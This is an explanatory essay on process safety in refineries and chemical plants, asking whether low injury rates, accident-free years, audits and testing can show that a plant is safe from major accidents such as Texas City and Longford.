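The Chemical Safety Board listed Texas City and Deepwater Horizon alongside five other US accidents, which it also chose because something had gone wrong.

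| Site and year | Injury record | Accident | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips chemical plant, Texas, 1989 | Several million hours without a lost-time incident | Explosions and fires killed 23 | Hazard analysis, enforcement of work permits, safe distance between people and hazardous equipment |
| Valero refinery, Texas, 2007 | Low injury rate | Fire seriously burned four | Management of change reviews, analysis of how fire could spread to nearby equipment, a way to stop the flow of fuel |
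| Bayer CropScience, West Virginia, 2008 | Low injury rate | Explosion killed two and injured eight | Safety review before startup, adequate training on new equipment |
| CITGO refinery, Texas, 2009 | National safety award for that year | Major fire and release of hydrofluoric acid | Not stated in the list |
| Tesoro refinery, Washington, 2010 | Same national award a few weeks earlier | Heat exchanger ruptured and seven died | Evaluation of safeguards, control of repeated leaks, monitoring of the exchanger's operating conditions |

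The oddest of these awards went to CITGO's refinery in 2010 for its safety performance in 2009, the year of the fire and acid release. The trade association that gave the award relied entirely on records of injuries, illnesses and deaths, so an accident that hurt few people hardly counted against the site.

The missing safeguards also differed. At Phillips, nobody had used hazard analysis to look for the danger. At Tesoro, the staff knew about the leaks and had come to treat them as normal, and the company had not controlled them despite repeated hazard analyses.

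## Can injury rates or accident-free years predict a major accident?

The inquiries cannot settle whether injury rates or accident-free years predict a major accident, because investigators went only to sites where one had already happened. Suppose a country has 100 refineries. Ninety have low injury rates, and the other ten have high rates and are each three times as likely to explode. The 90 would still account for three out of every four explosions because there are so many of them. An investigator who visited only the wrecked refineries would find low injury rates at most of them and might conclude that injury rates don't predict explosions, even though the refineries with high rates were much more likely to explode.

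Testing whether injury rates predict major accidents requires data on refineries that did not explode as well as those that did. Low injury rates are normal in refining. After the Tesoro fire in 2010, an American Petroleum Institute official defended the industry by noting that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, against 5 in manufacturing as a whole. Johnson's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* also reports the reply of Bill Hoyle, a retired investigations manager at the Chemical Safety Board, that Texas City had a very low rate too while its process safety was "in shambles". That case proves that a low rate does not guarantee safety, but it does not prove that refineries with low rates are no safer than those with high ones. The official's figures don't settle this either, because a factory with many injuries may have nothing on site that could explode.

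The selection problem also applies to the physical hazards the inquiries found. Johnson reports a union survey, released about two years after Texas City, in which 90 percent of 51 refineries had at least one hazardous condition of the kind found there, such as vents open to the air or trailers near dangerous units. The union had a stake in the result, and only some refineries responded. But if the figure is even roughly right, these conditions were common at refineries that never had such an explosion. They are still dangerous, and engineers can explain step by step how an open vent and a nearby trailer lead to deaths. Nobody can explain in the same way how a sprained ankle leads to an overfull tower, so any link between injuries and explosions must be less direct, probably through the way a company is run.

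### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known argument for a link between injury rates and major accidents comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. He concluded that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

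The triangle combines the claim that small accidents outnumber large ones, which few people doubt, with the claim that both have the same causes. A low injury rate is reassuring about large accidents only if the second claim is true, so that preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. For example, a town might have 300 bicycle falls for every serious house fire, but smoother roads would not prevent any fires.

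A broader argument for a link between injury rates and major accidents does not depend on Heinrich's numbers. A culture of careful management, with good training and prompt repairs, may lead to both fewer cut hands and better-maintained relief valves. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) calls this "synergies of excellence". The idea is reasonable and close to the Baker Panel's own view of the underlying causes of most accidents.

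The safety consultant Fred Manuele, Heinrich's most persistent critic, calls it a myth in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that reducing accident frequency reduces severe injuries to the same degree. Nobody can check the original evidence. Dan Petersen, who helped write a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. *Safety+Health* also reports that Heinrich changed the ratio between editions without explaining why, and that he relied on accident reports by supervisors, some of whom had reason to blame the worker.

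Manuele objects even more strongly to another of Heinrich's figures, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88 percent of accidents. People who believe this retrain the worker but don't change the equipment or the way of working. Manuele reviewed more than 1,700 incident investigation reports and concluded that most of the problems lay in the system, which managers control. This matters especially for major accidents, where the decisive choices may be the size of a drum or the maintenance budget.

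In the late 1980s, when Michael Taubitz was global safety director of General Motors, he and his colleagues noticed that the hazards killing people were unrelated to sprains and strains. Senior managers there also believed that deaths would disappear if minor injuries fell almost to zero. Taubitz told Safety+Health that the triangle was "a huge barrier" to changing their minds.

Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer who defends Heinrich, told the same magazine that critics take the numbers too literally. For him the main point is that most big accidents come after earlier chances to correct the hazard. The earlier vapour releases at Texas City fit this description, but an injury rate includes such releases only if they hurt someone. LoMastro's point is strongest when the small event and the large one involve the same hazard.

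Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who studied Longford, fears that low injury rates may even go with more major accidents. In a passage that Elliott and colleagues quote, he argues that firms "attend to what is being measured, at the expense of what is not", so a company that works hard on its injury rate might neglect its major hazards. If the same safety culture prevents both injuries and major accidents, sites with low injury rates should have fewer major accidents. If the causes are separate, the injury rate should make no difference, and if Hopkins is right about attention, sites with low rates might have more. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing many sites, including those that had no major accident.

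### Chemical plants, mines and building firms

Elliott and colleagues made the most direct comparison of injury rates and accidents. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires sites that hold large amounts of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances to report their recent accidents. The researchers matched these reports for 1996–2000 with OSHA injury data for 1,086 sites. The average injury rate at these sites was 3.42.

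Of these sites, 95 had a chemical accident that injured someone. A partly overlapping group of 53 had one that killed someone, forced people to evacuate or take shelter, harmed the environment or did at least $100,000 of damage. In a simple comparison of averages, those 53 sites had an injury rate of 2.62, about a quarter lower than the 3.46 at the other sites.

This was mostly a difference between industries. Poultry processors have many injuries but hold fairly small amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries but hold large amounts. The researchers therefore gave each site a hazard score based on how many listed chemicals it held and how far the quantities exceeded the reporting thresholds. Among sites with similar scores, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and accidents of either kind. Sites with more than ten injuries per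 100 workers appeared to have more chemical accidents that hurt people, but a pattern that strong could easily have arisen by chance.

The researchers concluded that their data did not support the idea that a low injury rate is enough to show low accident risk. They found limited support for a weaker idea, that sites need good everyday safety to control major hazards but also need something more. On this view, a very high injury rate suggests poor control of major hazards, but a low rate is only weak evidence of good control.

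The study could have missed a real link of moderate size. Suppose the half of the sites with higher injury rates had one and a half times the accident risk of the other half. The expected split of the 95 accident sites would be 57 to 38, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A study of this size would miss such a link about half the time, and with only 53 accident sites it would miss it more often than not. Most of the accidents were also far smaller than Texas City, and only three of the 1,086 sites had a fatal one.

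Yorio and Moore (2018) studied many more sites in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* and found better evidence for a link. They used records from 27,446 US mines for 2000–2012 to test whether a mine's injuries and other incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Mines averaged 3.62 injuries with lost or restricted workdays per 200,000 hours worked in the year before a death, compared with 1.70 in other years and at other mines.

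Larger mines have more injuries of every kind and more deaths, so the study also adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident. The table gives the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death in the following year.

| Incident | Counted alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
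| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Ordinary injuries, which make up most of an injury rate, lost nearly all of their predictive value. Disabling injuries and events in which nobody was hurt kept some of theirs. About three-quarters of the no-injury events were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face. Any of these falls might have killed a miner standing underneath, so it is not surprising that the number of no-injury events helped to predict deaths.

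Yorio and Moore expect that a mine with fewer minor incidents will have fewer deaths, though by an unknown amount. Their data show an association but do not establish causation. Nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations and a fifth were coal mines. The models did not adjust for the type of mine, so part of the association may exist because some types are more dangerous than others. The outcome was any death, and very few mines had more than one in a year, so the study is mainly about accidents that kill one person at a time. It is good evidence about fatal roof falls but much weaker evidence about mine explosions.

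In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 years of monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked at ten construction companies. They found no association between deaths and the injury rate, which American companies call the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. They also estimated that changes in the rate were 96 to 98 percent random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate could reasonably predict its future one.

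The report's finding that injury rates were not associated with deaths is hard to weigh, because it gives neither the number of deaths nor the size of any effect that the data could rule out. Its total of 3.26 trillion hours of work is almost certainly a mistake, since that would require about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years. The report also infers from the missing association that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. This doesn't follow, because a rate that is 97 percent noise will correlate poorly even with things that share its causes.

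Injury rates are noisy. A company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, but Hallowell and colleagues calculate that its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.95. For a refinery with 1,000 workers and a rate of 0.3, the same method gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.9. The number of injuries there could double from one year to the next without any change in safety. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

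The evidence against a strong link between ordinary injuries and major accidents is therefore decent but not conclusive. The mining results suggest that it helps to count severe injuries and near misses that involve a deadly hazard. None of the three studies justifies the comfort BP's executives took from an improving injury rate.

### What thirty clean years are worth

A manager might cite the absence of major accidents instead of injury rates. The value of that record as evidence depends on how likely a badly run plant would be to have the same one.

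Suppose that a plant has a constant accident rate of *r* per year. In a short period *h*, the chance of no accident is about 1 − *rh*. A stretch of *T* years contains *T*/*h* such periods, and the plant must get through all of them. Multiplying the chances together gives (1 − *rh*) raised to the power *T*/*h*, and as the periods become shorter this approaches

chance of *T* clean years = exp(−*rT*)

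If one plant would have a major accident every 1,000 years on average and another would have one every 100 years, the chance of thirty years without a major accident is exp(−0.03), or 97 percent, at the safer plant and exp(−0.3), or 74 percent, at the more dangerous one. A clean thirty-year record therefore favours the safer plant by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought a plant was equally likely to be of either type should, after a whole career of thirty clean years, be about 57 percent confident that it is the safer one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 333 clean years.

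An accident is far more informative than a year without one, but it comes too late to justify spending money on the plant beforehand. If the plant explodes in its thirtieth year, the odds become nearly 8 to 1 that it is the more dangerous type, even after allowing for the accident-free years before the explosion.

The formula assumes a constant rate. At a real plant, pipes corrode and experienced people leave, so the accident-free years of the 1990s may not reflect the plant's later condition.

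### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to work out how much a clean record can prove. Suppose that something has a probability *p* of failing each time it is used, and that it has worked *n* times in a row. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 percent:

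(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability per trial. If the true probability were higher, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The same rule works for years of operation, because the chance of no accidents in *T* years at a yearly rate *r* is exp(−*rT*), which falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3.

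Thirty clean years put an upper bound of 3/30 on the yearly accident rate, or one accident every ten years. This is good evidence that the plant doesn't have a major accident every five years, but nobody suspected a rate that high. To show by this method that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant would need 30,000 clean years. The United States had about 150 refineries in 2010. If they were all alike, together they would need 200 years without a major accident to reach that total. One accident would raise the requirement from 30,000 plant-years to about 47,000.

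The rule gives only the highest accident rate consistent with the record, and the plant may be much safer than that. An excellent refinery and a mediocre one can both have thirty accident-free years, and the rule will give the same rate for both.

### Why a control chart gives no early warning

Quality managers often use a control chart to decide whether a process has changed. They plot a count for each month or year and draw limits around the average, usually three standard deviations above and below it. For events that occur at random, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average count. A point outside the limits is unlikely to be due to chance, so they look for a cause.

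A control chart works well for hand injuries. If a refinery averages two a month, the upper limit is 2 + 3 × √2, or about 6.2, so seven injuries in one month would be a signal. If a bad batch of gloves raised the average to six, the chart would have nearly an 80 percent chance of signaling within three months.

If the chart tracks major explosions, again assuming one every 500 years at a well-kept refinery, the expected count is 0.002 a year and the upper limit is about 0.14. The lower limit would be below zero, so a low count can never be a signal. Every year without an explosion is a point at zero, within the limits. If maintenance slips and the risk rises tenfold, the points stay at zero until the first explosion, which is also the first point outside the limits.

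Some charts show the time between events instead, which works better when events are rare. But an interval ends only when an accident happens, and until then the growing gap looks like an improvement. Changing the chart's limits can't fix this.

A chart can give early warning if it tracks something that happens more often than blowouts. If Transocean's 71 kicks in 2009 were its yearly average, a year with more than 96 or fewer than 46 would fall outside the chart's limits. Given what happened at Macondo, charting how long crews took to notice each kick might have been even more useful. Choosing what to plot requires knowing how a blowout develops, and nobody could have learned that from a chart of past blowouts on a single rig.

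### What testing can prove

Engineers who write software for aircraft and railways face a similar problem before their product goes into service. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how anyone could show that such software meets its safety targets. The most often quoted target, for airliners, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

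Their method starts with an observer who knows nothing about the software beyond its test record and updates that observer's beliefs by Bayes' theorem. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion, or about 114,000 years. For a plant with thirty years without a major accident and no other evidence of safety, the formula gives an even chance of another thirty, but 95 percent confidence of avoiding one for only about the next 19 months.

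An observer with other good evidence can start from a more favourable belief, but most of the final confidence then comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

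Finding and fixing faults brings smaller gains as testing continues, because frequent faults tend to appear first and engineers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In data from one command and control system, the average time to the next failure was about 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. Raising it to 1,054 took a total of 74,364 units, almost twelve times as much testing for less than a fourfold improvement. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

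An improvement cycle that corrects causes only after failures occur has the same bias. It deals with hazards roughly in order of how often they cause failures, which may differ from the order of how many people they could kill. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that anyone relying on operating experience alone needs another long run without failure to be confident that it hasn't. Likewise, a refinery's past record becomes less useful as evidence of safety after it changes its equipment or halves its maintenance staff.

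Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in systems that rely on complex software, and that better statistics would not help because the evidence was too scarce. Proofs, good design practice and experience with earlier products could add confidence, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still held this view almost two decades later. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt became whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted. They also explained that what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, so their work did not set one numerical limit for all software, as it was commonly read to do.

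### When pooling helps

Combining records from many plants might provide enough years of operation to estimate the risk when one plant's record is too short. Elliott and colleagues found that, of the 15,219 sites that reported to the Environmental Protection Agency, about one in 900 had a fatal chemical accident during the five years, or roughly one for every 4,500 years of operation at a single site. No site could have learned this rate from its own history, but a regulator could use it to see whether the sites as a group were getting safer.

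But the average combines sites with very different accident rates. More than a quarter of the sites were farm supply wholesalers, and another 13 percent supplied water. Among the 1,086 mostly larger industrial sites in the injury comparison, 0.28 percent had a fatal accident, compared with 0.06 percent of the sites outside the scope of OSHA's injury surveys. A refinery manager who relied on the overall average would probably underestimate the refinery's risk, because the average includes so many lower-risk sites, such as those that store fertiliser.

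Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe this as a separate source of error. A large sample reduces uncertainty about the group's average, but it does not show that a particular plant or program belongs to the group. For software, they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity. Even with perfect similarity, the gain in confidence can be modest. If all ten products of a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known, their formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success.

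Pooling data works best with many copies of one design under similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that, before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell telephone switches had reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Copies of a design share its mistakes, so an unusual condition that none of them has encountered can make them all fail.

A plant can often pool tests of a barrier more easily than years without an explosion. By the rule of three, 300 successful tests of the same kind of relief valve show that it fails less than about once in 100 demands. Another 300 tests could show the same for an automatic shutdown system. If the two fail independently, they will fail together less than about once in 10,000 demands, and showing this takes 600 tests instead of 30,000. British guidelines for nuclear plants used similar reasoning in the early 1990s.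 Designers could not assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection if they needed greater reliability.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is accurate only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because an input that was hard for one team's program tended to be hard for the others. The Texas City refinery had neglected the level transmitter, the sight glass and the alarms, so multiplying their individual failure rates would have made an overflow look far less likely than it was.

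## Why did audits and reviews not remove the danger?

A company can send people to check its safeguards without waiting for an accident, as BP and Esso both did repeatedly before their disasters. In some of these reviews nobody noticed the danger, while in others people described it clearly and senior managers did too little about it. Better auditing would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

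### Audits that missed the danger

Esso's safety management system at Longford had eleven elements and about 140 manuals and other documents, and many specialists considered it world-class. A visiting team assessed the system in March and April 1998, about six months before the explosion, but did not notice that Esso had never carried out the planned hazard study of Gas Plant 1. The operating manual was an officially controlled document kept in the control room, as the system required, but it had no procedure for a loss of warm oil.

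According to the Oil & Gas Journal, Esso had identified and assessed 390 risk scenarios for its operations in the area. A reviewer can check how well a company handled every scenario on such a list and still not notice that one is missing. Hopkins lists deficient auditing among the causes of the disaster.

BP employees from other sites audited process safety at Texas City in 2001 and 2004. Each audit took a week and covered the unit that later exploded, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that neither team made a finding about that unit. In the Board's view, the auditors looked mainly at management systems and did not verify what people actually did. The Baker Panel's account differs slightly, reporting that BP's audit teams spent 60 to 70 percent of their time checking compliance in the field. But the teams still mostly asked whether a refinery had the systems the rules required,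 not whether those systems kept the plant safe. Team members needed ten years of experience but no training in auditing, and some joined the team only a week before the audit.

A refinery can pass such an audit while its barriers decay. Suppose it has 500 safety devices and five no longer work. An auditor asks whether there is a testing procedure, whether every device has a test date and whether someone signed for the last test. All the answers can be yes if a technician signed without testing, or if a device failed the day after its test. If the auditor picks 20 devices at random and has them tested, the chance of finding any of the broken ones is less than 20%. The sample also can't include a device that is missing from the refinery's list, as the tower's level transmitter was missing from the list of critical equipment.

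Staff can also close an audit finding without fixing the fault. In 2002, auditors at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State found that fire water systems had not been tested, and staff recorded the finding as closed. Three years later, another team discovered that nobody had done the tests. The team wrote that the finding had been closed "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

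Sometimes people knew about a hazard but had put it in the wrong category. In 2003 BP assessed the risk of major accidents at Texas City and addressed the site's top 80 risks. According to BP's own investigation, which the Panel cites, those 80 included neither the blowdown drums nor the unit that exploded. Yet releases through the drums ranked second in a separate environmental assessment.

### What BP's managers heard between 2000 and 2005

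BP had an early warning in 2000, when its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland suffered a power failure, a burst steam main and a large fire within two weeks. Nobody was seriously hurt, which HSE attributed to good fortune. A BP task force made more than 800 recommendations, and three company engineers later wrote that staff had "unofficially sacrificed" safety to cost reductions. The Baker Panel found the lessons of Grangemouth strikingly similar to those of Texas City, but thought BP had largely treated the incidents as three separate events. It added that no one knows whether a fuller response would have prevented the explosion at Texas City.

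According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a new director of the Texas City refinery thought in 2002 that its equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which executives in London also saw. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and was seriously concerned about a major accident, although it rated personal safety as excellent. The team recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance, mostly for infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks. It also proposed a further study of what the processing units needed, but BP never did one.

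BP's vice-president for refining then asked how the site had got into such a poor state. In October 2002 a second team answered that the problems were "clearly linked" to reduced maintenance spending, which had fallen 41 percent during the 1990s. The same month, the vice-president told refinery leaders that the business was in a financial "crisis mode", and a manager at Texas City stopped all new training courses.

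Two reviews in September 2003 reached similar conclusions. In a maintenance assessment, the part of the refinery that contained the tower scored below the minimum in 22 of 24 categories. Auditors from BP's health and safety programme described the condition of the plant as poor and found that no one intervened when safety actions became overdue. They wanted managers to stop tolerating major risks that had not been addressed. BP responded with a programme that focused largely on whether workers followed the rules.

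In March 2004 BP's internal auditors reported weaknesses common to 35 business units, including a poor understanding of major hazards. The head of refining and marketing told managers to focus on vehicle safety and the control of hazardous jobs. The Texas City refinery also adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 percent. In August its process safety manager told colleagues that the refinery accounted for over 90 percent of BP's process safety losses in refining so far that year. The manager added that process safety accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare.

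By the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33 percent of the actions arising from its process safety investigations. The 79 percent completion rate for that year covered all process safety actions, so anyone who saw only that figure could miss how few lessons from incidents the refinery had applied. Late that year, BP's refining leaders asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The head of the refinery objected and got less than half of the cut reversed.

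In January 2005, after surveying 1,080 employees and interviewing 112, consultants from the Telos Group reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to two BP vice-presidents in February. They also asked for another $41 million, but in the 2006 budget. The refinery's business plan of 15 March, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

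BP had acted on some warnings. Maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, and the main repair programme dealt mostly with infrastructure rather than the processing units. The Baker Panel was more cautious than the Board about the role of budget cuts. It had too little information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money, but it believed that the company had not always provided enough.

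Esso also left a known weakness uncorrected. A 1994 risk assessment had found that the emergency shutdown system could not isolate the sections of Gas Plant 1 from one another. The Royal Commission saw no sign that anyone had acted on this. The unit held only enough fuel to burn for about two hours, but the fire lasted more than two days because fuel kept arriving from elsewhere.

### How people came to live with the danger

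The British sociologist Barry Turner called the years before a disaster its incubation period. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which draws on public inquiry reports, he describes an organisation that starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and rules to match. Events then occur that don't fit these beliefs, but people overlook or misread them, often because each person has only part of the information. These events accumulate until one of them triggers the disaster and exposes the rest. Turner's account fits Longford well, since hardly anyone there understood what cold would do to the steel.

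Turner also noticed that people may miss a danger because they are busy with a better-defined problem, which he called a decoy. The docks and tanks at Texas City may have been a decoy. They needed repair, and working on them let managers feel they were responding to the 2002 study.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how people can see a danger and still accept it. In January 1986 a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets failed and seven astronauts died. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. When engineers first found damage, they calculated that a seal could survive more and classed the risk as acceptable. Further flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When they found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead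 of with the original design.

This normalization of deviance also occurred during startups at Texas City, but there the operators departed from a written procedure, and an auditor could have caught them by comparing the procedure with the computer records. In Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and formally reviewed the problem each time. An auditor who checked only whether those reviews had taken place would have found little wrong.

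Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, focused on cost and effort in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described three boundaries around work, beyond which the company fails financially, staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. They soon notice when they overspend or overwork, but they may not notice that they have weakened a safety barrier, because the other barriers still prevent an accident.

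Each saving can look safe to the person who makes it. At Texas City, different people postponed repairing the transmitter, placed trailers near the drum, and reduced training and staffing. None of these decisions would necessarily have led to disaster if the other safeguards had been sound.

Reporting made it harder for executives to see how these decisions added up. BP's refineries sent annual safety reports to the vice-president's staff, who combined them for the next level of management, and that level then prepared a report for the chief executive. The 2004 report described "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City. In *The Long View on Longford* (2018), an interview published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Andrew Hopkins says that people sometimes suppress bad news deliberately, but it often disappears because they summarise it for their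 superiors.

Fear of legal liability can soften the wording too. In *A Corporate Dilemma*, Hopkins writes that companies often encourage auditors to call deficiencies "challenges" or "improvement opportunities", which makes them sound less urgent. He also cites a former Esso employee who said that staff were warned not to put anything in an email that someone might later use against the company. Directors may therefore not see a danger that is obvious at the plant. But this does not fully explain what happened at BP, because the two vice-presidents heard the Telos findings directly.

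They and the refinery's managers also had incentives to wait. BP's performance contracts counted deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but included no measure of process safety. A manager who replaced an old vessel would bear the cost that year, but any accident this prevented might have happened long afterwards. The Telos consultants found that people thought it more acceptable to save on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". This was realistic, because the refinery had had nine managers since 1997.

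Adding a process safety measure to the contracts would have helped, but people can manipulate that measure too. Hopkins told IChemE that instead of learning from an event, companies put enormous effort into arguing that it does not belong in the most serious category.

### Could better organisation have prevented these accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well people manage them. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene. Perrow considered chemical plants both complex and tightly coupled.

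Perrow thought extra safeguards might not solve the problem because they add parts that can fail or mislead. He thought changing the organisation might not solve it either, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that some organisations do run hazardous operations safely. They and their colleagues studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, decisions followed rank during routine work but shifted to whoever had the relevant expertise when operations became intense. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such high-reliability organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). These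 include a preoccupation with failure, which means treating small errors as signs of larger trouble, and a reluctance to simplify.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew on this work and criticised BP for oversimplifying. BP's internal auditors had found several kinds of weakness in 2004, including poor leadership and badly implemented safety systems, but the company concentrated on compliance with rules in response. BP's own staff already knew the theory, but this did not give them the money or authority to put it into practice. The company ran a survey on high reliability that year, and the refinery's process safety manager explained the idea of preoccupation with failure to colleagues. Investigators of the March 2004 fire used the same ideas and concluded that "bad news is not encouraged".

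The evidence for high reliability is also limited because the researchers chose organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined US nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found a series of dangerous near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high reliability theory did.

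Perrow may be right that some accidents are inevitable, but Texas City and Longford are poor examples. He meant accidents in which failures combine in unforeseen ways, and he thought these were rare. Texas City had a precedent in the 1994 overflow, and Longford had the old manual and the hazard study that Esso kept postponing. The physical details of both accidents were complicated, but people could have prevented them without predicting every detail.

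### How many plants had the same warnings and never exploded?

Accident investigators know that a disaster followed, so the warnings look clearer to them than they did to people at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, even though he asked them to judge as if they did not know it.

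Hopkins writes that "there are always warning signs" before accidents. He also told IChemE that there is always bad news at the lower levels of an organisation. If both are true, warning signs also exist at plants that never have a disaster, so a manager cannot tell from their presence which plant is about to explode.

The Baker Panel's evidence from BP's other refineries supports this. In 2002 the Carson refinery in California had 650 pressure relief valves overdue for inspection. In 2003 the Whiting refinery in Indiana had 534 critical alarm components overdue for testing. Even Cherry Point, which the Panel praised for its open and trusting culture, had 89 overdue safety valves in 2002. None of these refineries had an accident on the scale of Texas City in those years. BP's internal auditors also found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of the 35 business units, so this finding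 alone could hardly have singled out Texas City.

The most dramatic warning, that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months, also looks less remarkable given the site's record. The site had 23 deaths in 30 years, an average of one every 16 months. Some people had died in the same accident, so fatal accidents were less frequent than that, but the latest deaths had occurred only six months earlier. The forecast required no special insight into the tower or the blowdown drum, and it came only eight days before the explosion, too late for managers to do much about it.

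Other evidence did set Texas City apart. It had most of BP's process safety losses in refining, and it ranked 79th out of 82 US refineries for how often its equipment was available for use. The Telos consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the equipment. Contractors who also worked at other plants in the area told the consultants that Texas City had hazards not found elsewhere. Executives had good reason to think this refinery was unusually dangerous, although they could not have known that the tower would overflow.

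A warning about a plant can be right even if the plant does not explode. Suppose warnings correctly identified the refineries so badly maintained that each would have an explosion once every 50 years on average. About 49 out of 50 would still get through the following year without one, and managers who had done nothing would seem to have been right. Executives therefore cannot wait for a warning that predicts a particular explosion. Federal rules had for years required BP to complete a study of the pressure relief system in the unit that exploded, and that study was worth doing even if the chance of an explosion in any one year was only 2 percent.

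## What did the process industries change, and did it work?

After Texas City, regulators and trade associations wrote standards for measuring process safety directly, and US refineries have published fifteen years of results. Engineers also had methods, most of them older than Texas City, for identifying possible accidents that had never occurred.

### Two measures for each barrier

BP's accidents at Grangemouth in 2000 had already led HSE to work with Britain's chemical industry on a guide, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which many engineers know as HSG254. Under its method, managers list what could go wrong, identify the systems that prevent it, and choose one leading and one lagging indicator for each system. HSE calls this "dual assurance".

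Suppose the barrier is a set of high-level alarms. The leading indicator might be the share of alarm tests that technicians complete on time, and the lagging indicator might be the number of times the level in a vessel rises past its limit without an alarm. If technicians complete every test and alarms still fail in use, the tests are probably poor. If the tests are late but no alarm has failed, the refinery may just have been lucky.

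HSE meant these measures to supplement audits, which can come too rarely to catch a rapid decline.

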